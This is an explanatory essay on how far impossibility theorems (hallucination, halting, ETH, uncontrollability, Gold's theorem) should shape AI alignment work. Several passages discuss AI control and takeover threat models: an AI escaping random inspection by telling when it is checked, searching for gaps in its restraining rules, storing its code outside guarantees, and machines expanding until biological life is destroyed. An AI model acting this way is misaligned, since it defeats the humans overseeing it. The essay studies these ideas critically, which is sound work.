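# How to judge impossibility arguments about AI error and alignment

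## What an impossibility argument claims

An impossibility argument claims that no system of a stated class can meet a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Two famous examples come from logic and computer science. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements cannot be proved from a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and a few years later Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Researchers now make such arguments about artificial intelligence. Some hold that language models, the programs behind chatbots, must hallucinate, meaning they present false or unsupported statements as fact. Others hold that no one can verify that an AI is safe, that is, establish by proof or test that it meets a stated safety requirement. Others argue against reliable corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct, modify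 or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have to decide how far impossibility arguments should change their beliefs and their work. The answer depends largely on details missing from the headlines.

### The parts of a headline claim

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) argued that better architectures, datasets or fact-checking mechanisms cannot eliminate hallucination. Hidde de Vries, in the personal blog post *Researchers show that hallucination is inevitable*, reported that a theorem by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) means language models "will therefore always hallucinate". The abstract of their paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, now includes a condition: models will inevitably hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers".

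One strength of the claim is its breadth. It applies to every computable language model, meaning any program that returns some output for every prompt in finite time. That includes all existing chatbots and any that engineers could build on ordinary computers, whatever the training data.

The argument requires a model to agree exactly with a "ground truth", a function that fixes one correct output for every possible input. A single mismatch among infinitely many inputs counts as hallucination. This definition is much broader than what a lawyer means when complaining that a chatbot invented a court case.

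The argument assumes that the ground truth can be any computable function, and that training can use any finite number of examples and any finite amount of time. Unlimited training is an idealization, an assumption that theorists know is false of real systems but make so that they can prove something. This idealization does not weaken the argument, because it favours the model. If a model must fail even with unlimited training, then training it less would not prevent the failure.

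Xu and colleagues used these ingredients to prove that every such model gets some ground truth wrong. They extended the theorem to real chatbots in one sentence, reasoning that the formal world is part of the real world, so real models must hallucinate too. But the function that a model gets wrong in the proof need not resemble anything people ask about. Here, as in most impossibility arguments, researchers assert the step from theorem to real systems without proving it. It is hard to see how mathematics alone could prove it, because it is partly a claim about what people ask and how much error they can tolerate.

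### A small diagonal argument

The theorem's proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A table can show a version with three answerers and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | **yes** | no | no |
| h2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| h3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

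The bottom row flips each entry on the bold diagonal, so h1 is wrong on question 1, h2 on question 2 and h3 on question 3. An answerer may still be right on other questions, as h1 is on question 2. The same method works for an endless list h1, h2, h3, ... if we define the truth about question n as the opposite of the n-th answerer's output. Every answerer on the list is then wrong on at least one question. If a program can generate the list, a program can also work out the truth by running the n-th answerer on question n and reversing the result.

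The program that works out the truth is itself an answerer that never errs, but it cannot be on the list because it would have to disagree with itself at its own place. The argument therefore establishes that no list a program can generate contains every computable answerer, but not that there are questions no answerer can get right.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explicitly states the premise that the ground truth must lie outside the listed models. Yet its proof begins by listing "all computable LLMs" and treats both the list and the resulting ground truth as computable. If a computable LLM is any program from prompts to answers, these statements cannot all be true, because a computable ground truth would itself be on the list. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing a narrower list, or a single model, before they construct the ground truth.

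Proving that errors must occur does not establish how often they occur. A stronger construction, which requires more than two possible answers, makes the truth about question n differ from the outputs of all the first n answerers. Each answerer then errs on infinitely many questions, but an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. The construction forces the thirty-first answerer to err on question 31 and every question after it, but those questions together come up with probability $2^{-30}$, or less than once in a billion. The same errors could be common under a different distribution of questions, and the theorem does not establish which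 distribution is the real one.

There is also no reason to think that someone would want to ask question 31. The "truth" about it consists only of disagreement with some rows of a table, not of any fact about medicine or geography.

### The halting problem

Turing's halting result has the same structure, but nobody has to invent the truth, because whether a given program eventually stops has a definite answer.

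Suppose someone had written a perfect checker, a program that takes any program and any input and reports, always correctly and after a finite time, whether that program stops on that input. We could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses the checker to test whether that program would stop on its own text. Contrary loops forever if the checker reports "stops", and stops at once if it reports "never stops". When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker reports about it, which makes the report wrong. So no perfect checker can exist.

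Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. Plenty of programs obviously stop, such as one that prints a word and ends, and plenty obviously loop forever. A checker can still settle those cases and report "don't know" for the rest without contradicting the theorem, and programmers can choose to write only programs of a kind that a checker can handle. The result matters for AI because Rice's theorem extends it from halting to other properties of what programs do, potentially including harmful behaviour.

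### Worst cases and frequencies

Both proofs work by constructing a bad case. They are worst-case results, so they concern the hardest possible input and don't show how often that input occurs.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, illustrates the gap between the worst case and the typical case. The task is to determine whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 100 variables, there are about $10^{30}$ possible assignments. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every formula, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. Engineers still routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, because the formulas in that work tend to have structure that a solver can exploit. An average-case result, which would bound the solver's typical running time on a fixed distribution of formulas, would describe this situation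 better.

For safety, the useful counterpart is a probabilistic guarantee, which bounds how often a system fails under a stated distribution of inputs. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from those a system will meet in use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand or more, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower than that, but failures are still possible, and the bound holds only while inputs come from the same distribution. An adversary who searches for the worst case changes the distribution, so the guarantee no longer applies.

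### Results that depend on a conjecture

The diagonal argument and the undecidability of the halting problem are unconditional, meaning they don't depend on any unproved conjecture. For limits on speed, unconditional lower bounds for general models of computation are "far beyond current techniques", according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), so theorists commonly prove conditional results instead. These show that if one problem is as hard as it looks, another is too.

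*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves such a result about self-attention. This is the operation that relates each piece of a text to every other piece in a transformer, the standard design for language models. The obvious way to compute it takes four times as much work when the text doubles in length. The paper proves that this quadratic growth is unavoidable, even for approximate answers, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false.

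SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) are conjectures about SAT. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes ETH as a claim about worst-case time. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT, in which each clause joins three variables or their negations, needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables for some fixed $c > 0$. Under SETH, the required time gets arbitrarily close to $2^n$, the time needed to try every assignment, as clauses get longer.

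Both conjectures were refuted in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the news in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the Computational Complexity blog. OpenAI published an algorithm that solves SAT with clauses of any fixed length in time roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. For large enough $n$, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of $n$, which refutes both ETH and SETH. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation with no human input. Both refutations came with computer-checked proofs.

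The theorem that self-attention is quadratic unless SETH is false is still true. But because SETH is false, the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe that attention must be quadratic, or that it need not be. As Computational Complexity cautioned, a conjecture can fail while the things it implied remain true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) puts the number of lower bounds based on ETH alone in the hundreds, if not thousands, and theorists now have to ask what else might support each one.

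*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that certain attention bounds first stated under SETH follow directly from the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. This is the conjecture that, given two large collections of 0/1 vectors, no algorithm can find a pair that never have a 1 in the same position much faster than by comparing all pairs. If the conjecture is true, these bounds hold even if SETH is false.

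How much comfort that offers is debatable. SETH no longer supports the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, and similar conjectures have fared poorly of late. In the Computational Complexity post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, published a note he had written two years earlier about why people believed ETH and two other hardness conjectures. For each, he had little evidence beyond his own opinion and the fact that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. All three had just been refuted within about a month. For 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that sum to zero, the exponent in the running time came down from the believed 2 to 1.9992. A fourth conjecture he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

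The refutation of ETH has changed almost nothing for people who need to solve formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods that practical solvers already use. So just as a proved limit may not matter in practice, refuting a supposed limit may not help anyone solve practical problems.

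### Five kinds of limit

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed several dozen impossibility claims relevant to AI and sorted them into five kinds. They attribute most of these claims to a mismatch of size, as when we have to choose among infinitely many hypotheses using finite evidence.

- Deduction covers limits on reaching certainty by proof, most of them relatives of the diagonal argument. The AI example is unverifiability: no general method can verify the behaviour of every program or agent.
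- Indistinguishability arises when different causes produce the same data. Someone who watches an agent act cannot separate its preferences from its way of planning without further assumptions. A chess program that keeps losing may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well.
- Induction concerns generalizing from limited experience. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Once problems have some structure, certain algorithms do better.
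- Trade-offs occur when several desirable properties cannot hold together. An AI that serves many people runs into Arrow's theorem, by which no voting method turns individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions.
- Intractability means that an answer exists but costs too much to compute. The survey's example is an attempt to build a machine's ethics from the bottom up, and the quadratic bound on self-attention would belong here too.

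Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems they list are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. One proof that people cannot predict a superhuman AI depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. It also rules out only precise and consistent prediction, so forecasts that are usually good enough may still be possible.

They were just as critical of Yampolskiy's own earlier argument that humanity cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence, which their table marks as proved "under degenerate conditions". The argument concerns explicit control, in which the agent takes each order literally. By the same reasoning, nobody can have explicit control over any sufficiently complex agent, including other people and themselves. People direct one another well enough to run hospitals and railways, so the proof does not rule out the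 ordinary control those institutions depend on. It also does not show whether ordinary control would be enough for a superhuman AI.

Some researchers have concluded that nobody will ever obtain a proof of perfect safety, because deduction has limits and no one knows the axioms of the physical world. They said that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but could not say how strong a guarantee would be enough.

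## Three views of what a proven limit should change

People who accept the same theorem can still disagree about what to do next. Some treat it as binding and want nothing built until the builders have shown that the limit does not apply to them. Others think such theorems mostly describe a harder problem than the one people actually face. A third group uses a limit to help decide which requirement to give up. The same person can hold more than one of these views. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is a leading defender of the strictest view, but he and Brcic also value impossibility results because they "guide the direction for future efforts".

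### Limits bind

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) said that standard practice in computer science is to check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. He found no such check for the control problem, which asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Several researchers had written that they expected a solution, but he treated their statements as opinions. He argued that the burden of proof is "on those who claim that the problem is solvable". In *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen added that the proof should ideally be constructive, meaning that it should provide a way to control the AI as well as show that one exists.

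He expects no such proof because safe control requires people to foresee what a machine will do, or at least check that it will stay within bounds, and he thinks they can do neither with a superintelligence, an AI smarter than any person. Anyone who could foresee every decision it makes could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he described a regress in which whatever verifies the AI, even another AI, needs verifying in turn. More computing raises the probability that a program is free of errors, but never to certainty.

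Engineers in other fields accept a high probability of safety. Yampolskiy thinks AI needs a perfect guarantee, because nobody gets a second try after an extinction, and for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* likewise says that with stakes this high, "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence".

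A guarantee of permanent control is a lot to ask, as Yampolskiy's own comparisons make clear. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises of arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. In their reconstruction, Yampolskiy likens permanent control to a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. Its makers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs, and keep it that way for a hundred years or more while the system modified itself and dealt with hostile people. The system could also store parts of its code outside itself, where no guarantee would cover them.

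*On Controllability of AI* divides control into four types and illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. To rule out safe explicit control, Yampolskiy uses the order "Disobey!", which no system can consistently obey or disobey. He objects to delegated control because it leaves the machine in charge, as parents are in charge of a baby. He says implicit and aligned control trade safety against control without guaranteeing either.

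The formal parts of this case are its weakest. An order that nobody could carry out is no evidence about orders like "stop". The argument about prediction rules out foreseeing every decision, but safety may require foreseeing only a few things about those decisions. A beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict that they will all be legal. Yampolskiy also cites the Good Regulator Theorem, which holds that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and argues that people cannot model a superintelligence. As Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. One reader of *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* complained that the paper offers no support for the claim that nothing between the two extremes of control can work. This is a serious gap, because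 most alignment researchers are aiming for implicit and aligned control, which lie between those extremes.

These objections don't remove the burden of proof on developers, because that burden doesn't depend on any theorem. If a mistake would be irreversible, not knowing how to avoid it is a reason not to take the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, put a burden on people who call safe AI impossible, because they are making a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, and one counterexample would refute it. The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky's point is about what to believe, and someone who accepts it can still think a company should have to show its design is safe before switching it on.

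Yampolskiy concludes that AI should not be developed without proof that people can control it, according to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of his 2024 book. In *Don't Build Gods*, a 2026 interview on The Great Simplification podcast, he still rejected controllable superintelligence as a goal and favoured narrow tools for specific problems. The show notes describe his estimate of the odds of extinction, above 99%, as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast".

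He also tells safety researchers not to give up, because they "can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that partial safety does not exist. If making AI safer is worth the effort, then the probability that an AI is safe matters, and the argument has to be about how high that probability can go.

### Can error correction contain a machine that changes itself?

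Remmelt Ellen, who organizes research on the limits of AI control, and Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, make the stronger claim that even an AI that starts with good goals would lose them. Ellen presented the argument in an online essay, *The Control Problem*. A forum post, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, lays it out in nine steps.

1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment.
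2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself therefore has effects that it cannot foresee.
3. Sometimes one of its parts will come to act in ways that favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. The control needed to hold off this selection is greater than the control available to any system.
6. Over time, growth-oriented parts replace the others.
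7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions. Making silicon chips, for example, takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values it began with.

Ellen and Landry call this process substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a system is made of. It doesn't require the AI to want anyone dead. The post compares it to cancer, where the immune system suppresses most cells that start to grow abnormally, but one that escapes can kill the host.

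The post's defenders and critics agree that the whole argument depends on the fifth step. Its defenders accept that error correction works very well on individual bits, and that backups work in aeronautics, where the code does not constantly change. They doubt that error correction works for a system that keeps learning, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as an error. The post's question is whether the world is more like a gas, whose pressure is predictable because the motions of its atoms average out, or like three bodies orbiting one another, where even the smallest error in a forecast grows exponentially.

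In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic denied that small errors have to compound. The critic argued that people run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and not operating at the limit of what they can manage, and that a superintelligence should be better at this than people are. A defender replied that a door came off a Boeing Max in flight even after two crashes had put both the company and the regulator on alert. Perhaps someone on the shop floor had been distracted and someone else had skipped an inspection. The defender argued that control usually works but fails in the places where nobody thought to look. Another defender argued that adding intelligence means adding components, and that the number of possible interactions among components grows exponentially.

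The Boeing case shows that control can fail, which nobody disputed. It doesn't show that failures must accumulate until everyone is dead, and commercial flying remains very safe. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure stays at 1% a year, a system has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and is certain to fail eventually. But if the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that the system ever fails is below 20%. Ellen and Landry's argument requires the risk to stop falling at some point, and its fifth step amounts to asserting that it must.

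Another commenter suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, or on an incompetent superintelligence that neglected to monitor itself. The post's author answered that it does not assume infinite time, and that the AI fails because the task is impossible, not because it devoted too few resources to the task. That answer restates the fifth step. Someone else pointed out that an aligned AI could work out the argument and shut down before it went wrong. The reply was that an AI that found alignment impossible might equally stop caring about alignment.

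On *The Control Problem*, a critic asked why there are still cows in India. The critic argued that eating them would be useful, yet humans, the more intelligent species, have not done so for many generations. Ellen objected that people depend on the living world and on one another, whereas self-sufficient machines would not. The critic concluded that these arguments showed at best "practical unsolvability, not absolute in-principle logical unsolvability". Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would also justify doing everything possible to restrict AI development.

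No public proof of the fifth step supports the stronger claim. The post describes a proof as beyond its scope, and when a reader asked for a link to one, a defender replied that people might not recognize a proof written in an unfamiliar analytical language. According to the undated project page *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Landry has formalized his reasoning in such a language, but "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation". The project set out to build one from a toy model that uses simple yes-or-no functions to represent the AI and the system that keeps it aligned. Researchers vary how complex the functions are and how thoroughly they scramble information. Until someone completes that work, the argument describes a way aligned AI could fail but doesn't estimate how likely that failure is.

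### Theorems that miss the practical question

Limits can also reassure. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* attacks the argument that AI will stay weak because of computational complexity, which is how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam had reasoned that designing a mind might take effort proportional to the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then put in twice the effort, but the mind it designed would be only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and progress would stall.

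Gwern reconstructed the general argument in eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have small long-term consequences.
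6. So an AI that becomes the best agent has small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all of them together do too.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AIs will change little in the long run.

Gwern wrote that the logic is valid but that each of the first five premises is "either questionable or false". The third overlooks constant factors, which complexity theory deliberately ignores. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one has a million times more computing power. A small advantage may also matter a great deal. Gwern quoted the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who noted that robots trying to defeat humanity would not have to solve every hard problem quickly, but would "merely need to be smarter than us".

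Most of the ways round a hardness result apply to the first premise. A hardness proof usually concerns an algorithm that always finds the exact best answer, on every input, without using chance. Programmers can relax any of these demands:

- They can randomize, accepting a small chance of error and repeating the run until that chance is negligible.
- They can settle for good average-case performance. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, is intractable in the worst case, yet people have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly.
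- They can specialize. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs about $n \log n$ steps for $n$ items, but a method designed only for numbers or strings can be faster.
- They can approximate. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.
- They can change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way does fine once someone paints lines on the floor.

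Gwern adds that a hardness result may rest on an open conjecture that could be false. His example is the widely held belief that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

The essay makes a good case that hardness theorems won't keep AI from becoming powerful. The same reasoning applies less easily to limits on safety, because someone may be looking for the worst case. Nobody chooses the addresses of an ordinary delivery company's customers to produce the worst possible tour. But people may hunt for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, and a capable AI might itself search for gaps in the rules that restrain it.

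### What an adversary does to the ways round

Average-case performance suffers most. Gwern's example is Quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one item, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, and repeating this on each part. Sorting a million items usually takes about 28 million comparisons. An attacker who knows how the program picks its items can arrange the list so that each round removes only one. Sorting then takes about 500 billion comparisons, which can bring down a server.

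Randomization fixes this weakness. If the program picks its items at random, an attacker can't prepare a bad list in advance, and the slow case becomes very unlikely on every list. Inspectors can similarly check a random 1% of an AI's actions. If the AI can't tell which actions they will check, it has a 99% chance of escaping notice when it misbehaves once, but less than a 1% chance when it misbehaves 500 times. Random checks therefore work well against repeated small harms but badly against a single catastrophe, which is the case that worries Yampolskiy. They also fail if the AI can tell when someone is checking.

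Whether an approximate solution is good enough depends on how much harm a small error does. A tour that is 0.05% too long uses 0.05% more fuel, but a set of rules that captures 99.95% of what people care about may not be 99.95% as good, because an optimizer will tend to sacrifice the missing 0.05% if that raises its score. Goodhart's law, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey as an unproved limit, describes how a numerical measure of success tends to diverge from the success it was meant to track.

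Specialization and changing the problem hold up better. An engineer can build a system simple enough to check, or give it so few permissions that its worst behaviour does little damage. Yampolskiy accepts this. He calls a program that plays only tic-tac-toe fully controllable, and he prefers narrow tools, which is an escape by specialization. But he objects to the loss of capability, since he thinks that "restricted intelligence can't outperform".

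Attackers can also change the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways the US National Security Agency got at encrypted data without breaking the mathematics. The agency intercepted computers in the mail to implant hardware, tapped cables and stole keys. A proof that a code is hard to break did little for people whose machines had been altered. The essay therefore supports a warning as well as a reassurance, because theorems often miss the practical question, whether they prove safety or danger.

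### Limits as a guide to what to give up

In *The Control Problem*, Ellen lists problems that people worked on before learning they were impossible. One is building a data store spread over many computers that always gives consistent answers, is always available, and tolerates breaks in the network. Nobody can build that, but distributed databases are widely used. Their engineers decide whether to give up consistency or availability when the network breaks. A bank might refuse a payment rather than risk a wrong balance, while a shop might show a customer an out-of-date basket rather than none.

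The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought that a limit on regulators he had proved might be useful in this way. He wrote that the conservation of energy had also seemed "merely negative, merely an obstruction" when physicists first announced it, but that engineers then found it of the greatest value. On this view, an impossibility proof is a list of things that cannot all be true, and the useful work is finding which one to drop, which can take a long time.

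### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics predicts only probabilities. Two electrons prepared in the same way can give different results in the same measurement. Some physicists suspected that a hidden variable, some difference between the electrons that the theory left out, fixed each result in advance. In his 1932 book *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables.

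Von Neumann considered a large collection of systems and the average result, written $\langle A \rangle$, of measuring a quantity $A$ on them. He assumed that averages add up,

$$\langle A + B \rangle = \langle A \rangle + \langle B \rangle,$$

for any two quantities, including pairs that no experiment can measure together. With some milder assumptions, this implies that every average has the form $\langle A \rangle = \mathrm{Tr}(\rho A)$. Here $A$ stands for the matrix that represents the quantity in quantum mechanics, $\rho$ is a matrix that describes the collection, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the product.

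If hidden variables existed, we could in principle sort the systems until every member of a collection gave the same result for each quantity. The results would then have no spread, so $\langle A^2 \rangle = \langle A \rangle^2$ for every $A$. No matrix $\rho$ satisfies this for all quantities at once. Von Neumann concluded that such collections cannot exist, and that hidden variables would require quantum mechanics to be wrong.

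The problem is the additivity assumption. Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, criticized it in 1935, but few physicists noticed. The physicist John Bell independently made the same criticism in a 1966 paper. An electron's spin, measured along any direction and in suitable units, is always +1 or −1. In quantum mechanics, the spin along the diagonal between the $x$ and $y$ directions is $(\sigma_x + \sigma_y)/\sqrt{2}$, and the averages obey this formula in every experiment. Suppose a single electron carries hidden values for all three spins, and these values obey the formula too. The $x$ and $y$ spins would add up to −2, 0 or 2, so the diagonal spin would have to be $-\sqrt{2}$, 0 or $\sqrt{2}$, but measuring it always gives +1 or −1.

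A hidden-variable theory therefore cannot have additive values for individual electrons. But it only has to reproduce the additive averages that experimenters observe, and it can do so if the individual departures from additivity cancel out over many electrons. Hermann saw that von Neumann had taken a rule known to hold for ordinary quantum collections and applied it to the finer collections whose existence was in question. Bell wrote down a simple hidden-variable model of a single spin, which the proof had seemed to rule out.

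David Bohm had already published a fuller counterexample in 1952, a theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. It developed an idea that Louis de Broglie had presented in 1927, five years before von Neumann's book. Bohm's theory gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Bell wrote in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (1982) of the suspicion that "what is proved by impossibility proofs is lack of imagination".

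Bell also proved a limit on hidden-variable theories. In Bohm's theory, what happens to one particle can depend instantly on a distant one. In 1964, using assumptions much harder to reject than von Neumann's, Bell proved that any hidden-variable theory that matches quantum mechanics must have this feature. Experimenters have since confirmed the quantum predictions that his theorem relies on. Physicists can still have hidden variables, but only if they give up the principle that influences never travel faster than light.

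Some philosophers think this is close to what von Neumann meant. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Hermann and Bell had misread him. When no experiment can measure $A$ and $B$ together, their sum has to be defined, and Bub takes additivity to be part of that definition. On this reading, the proof shows that a hidden-variable theory cannot treat the quantities of quantum mechanics as properties that particles have before anyone measures them. Bohm's theory fits this, since in it a measured spin depends on the apparatus as well as on the particle. Dennis Dieks defended a similar reading in 2017, and David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018 that von Neumann had overlooked something. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether von Neumann claimed a broader result than he had proved.

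### Learning a language and speaking it

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published *Language Identification in the Limit*, a paper about learning from examples. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a collection the learner knows. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that for many natural collections, no learner can succeed on every language in the collection. This includes any collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

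A small example shows why. Let the strings be the whole numbers, including the negative ones. For each whole number, one candidate language contains that number and everything above it. One further candidate contains all whole numbers. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up". The learner must eventually guess this, because otherwise it fails when that is the true language. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner settles on one of these guesses, that guess is wrong. If it keeps changing its guess in this way, the adversary ends up revealing every whole number, and the learner fails on the language that contains them all.

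Children do learn languages, mostly without anyone listing ungrammatical sentences for them. Gold suggested where the assumptions might fail. Human languages might form a much smaller class than the theorem allows for, children might receive corrections that nobody had recognized as corrections, or they might hear sentences in an order that makes learning easier than the adversary's order does. Many linguists and philosophers took the theorem to support the idea that children are born with strong expectations about grammar.

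Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), instead dropped the requirement that the learner name the language. They kept Gold's adversary and allowed any countable list of infinite languages. The learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language and, after some point, make no more mistakes. They proved that this is always possible. In the example with whole numbers, the learner can simply name a number larger than any it has seen, which is correct from the first step whichever language the adversary picked.

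For harder lists, their method keeps track of the languages that contain every string seen so far. One of these is called critical if it lies entirely inside all the others that come earlier on the list. Each wrong language listed before the true one either contains all of it or drops out once the adversary reveals a string that the wrong language lacks, so the true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical language further down the list must then lie inside the true one. The method therefore picks the last critical language in the part of the list it has reached and outputs an unseen string from it, which is then valid even if the chosen language is wrong.

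Gold's theorem is an example of a circumvented limit. The theorem still stands, but people avoided its practical conclusion by dropping an assumption. Chatbots produce grammatical sentences without having to identify English in Gold's sense. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result is also idealized. It puts no general bound on how long the learner keeps making mistakes, and the learner cannot tell when the mistakes have ended.

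The generator that always names a larger number avoids errors, but it never goes below the smallest number it has seen. If the true language contains all integers, it therefore leaves out infinitely many valid strings. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied whether a generator can eventually stop making errors and still be able to produce every unseen string of the language. They proved that this is impossible for a broad class of generators, including those that predict one token at a time as language models do, whenever identification in Gold's sense is impossible. It becomes possible if the learner also sees examples of strings that do not belong to the language.

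Full coverage is a severe demand, but later results show that a generator can achieve much of it. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Fan Wei gave a method that always covers some positive fraction of the true language, and in a follow-up the same year they raised the guaranteed fraction to one half. No method can guarantee more, since the adversary reveals strings as fast as the generator can name them. Over about half a century, the claim that "no one can learn a language from examples" developed into a fairly exact account of how much breadth a generator must give up to avoid errors.

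### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about which requirement matters. The forum post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposed a $10 million prize for a proof that aligning AI is impossible. One commenter expected any such proof to resemble the halting problem, and another replied, "We don't need a fully-general alignment tester; we just need one aligned AI." Ruling that out would take a much stronger theorem, showing that nobody can ever prove any AI aligned. The same commenter doubted that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop anyone who was 99.9% confident. Yampolskiy would say it should. If a thousand companies each launched a system with an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63%.

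Whether a proof's assumptions hold is often an empirical question that no proof can settle. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's premises with those of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures following each breakthrough as they have in the past. If he is right, the software doesn't have to be perfect the first time, and the comparison with perpetual motion is no longer persuasive. In the discussion of the prize, someone imagined a chief executive telling a senator that the proof's assumptions did not apply to his company. Hermann rightly made much the same objection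 to von Neumann, but she could name the assumption and explain why it failed.

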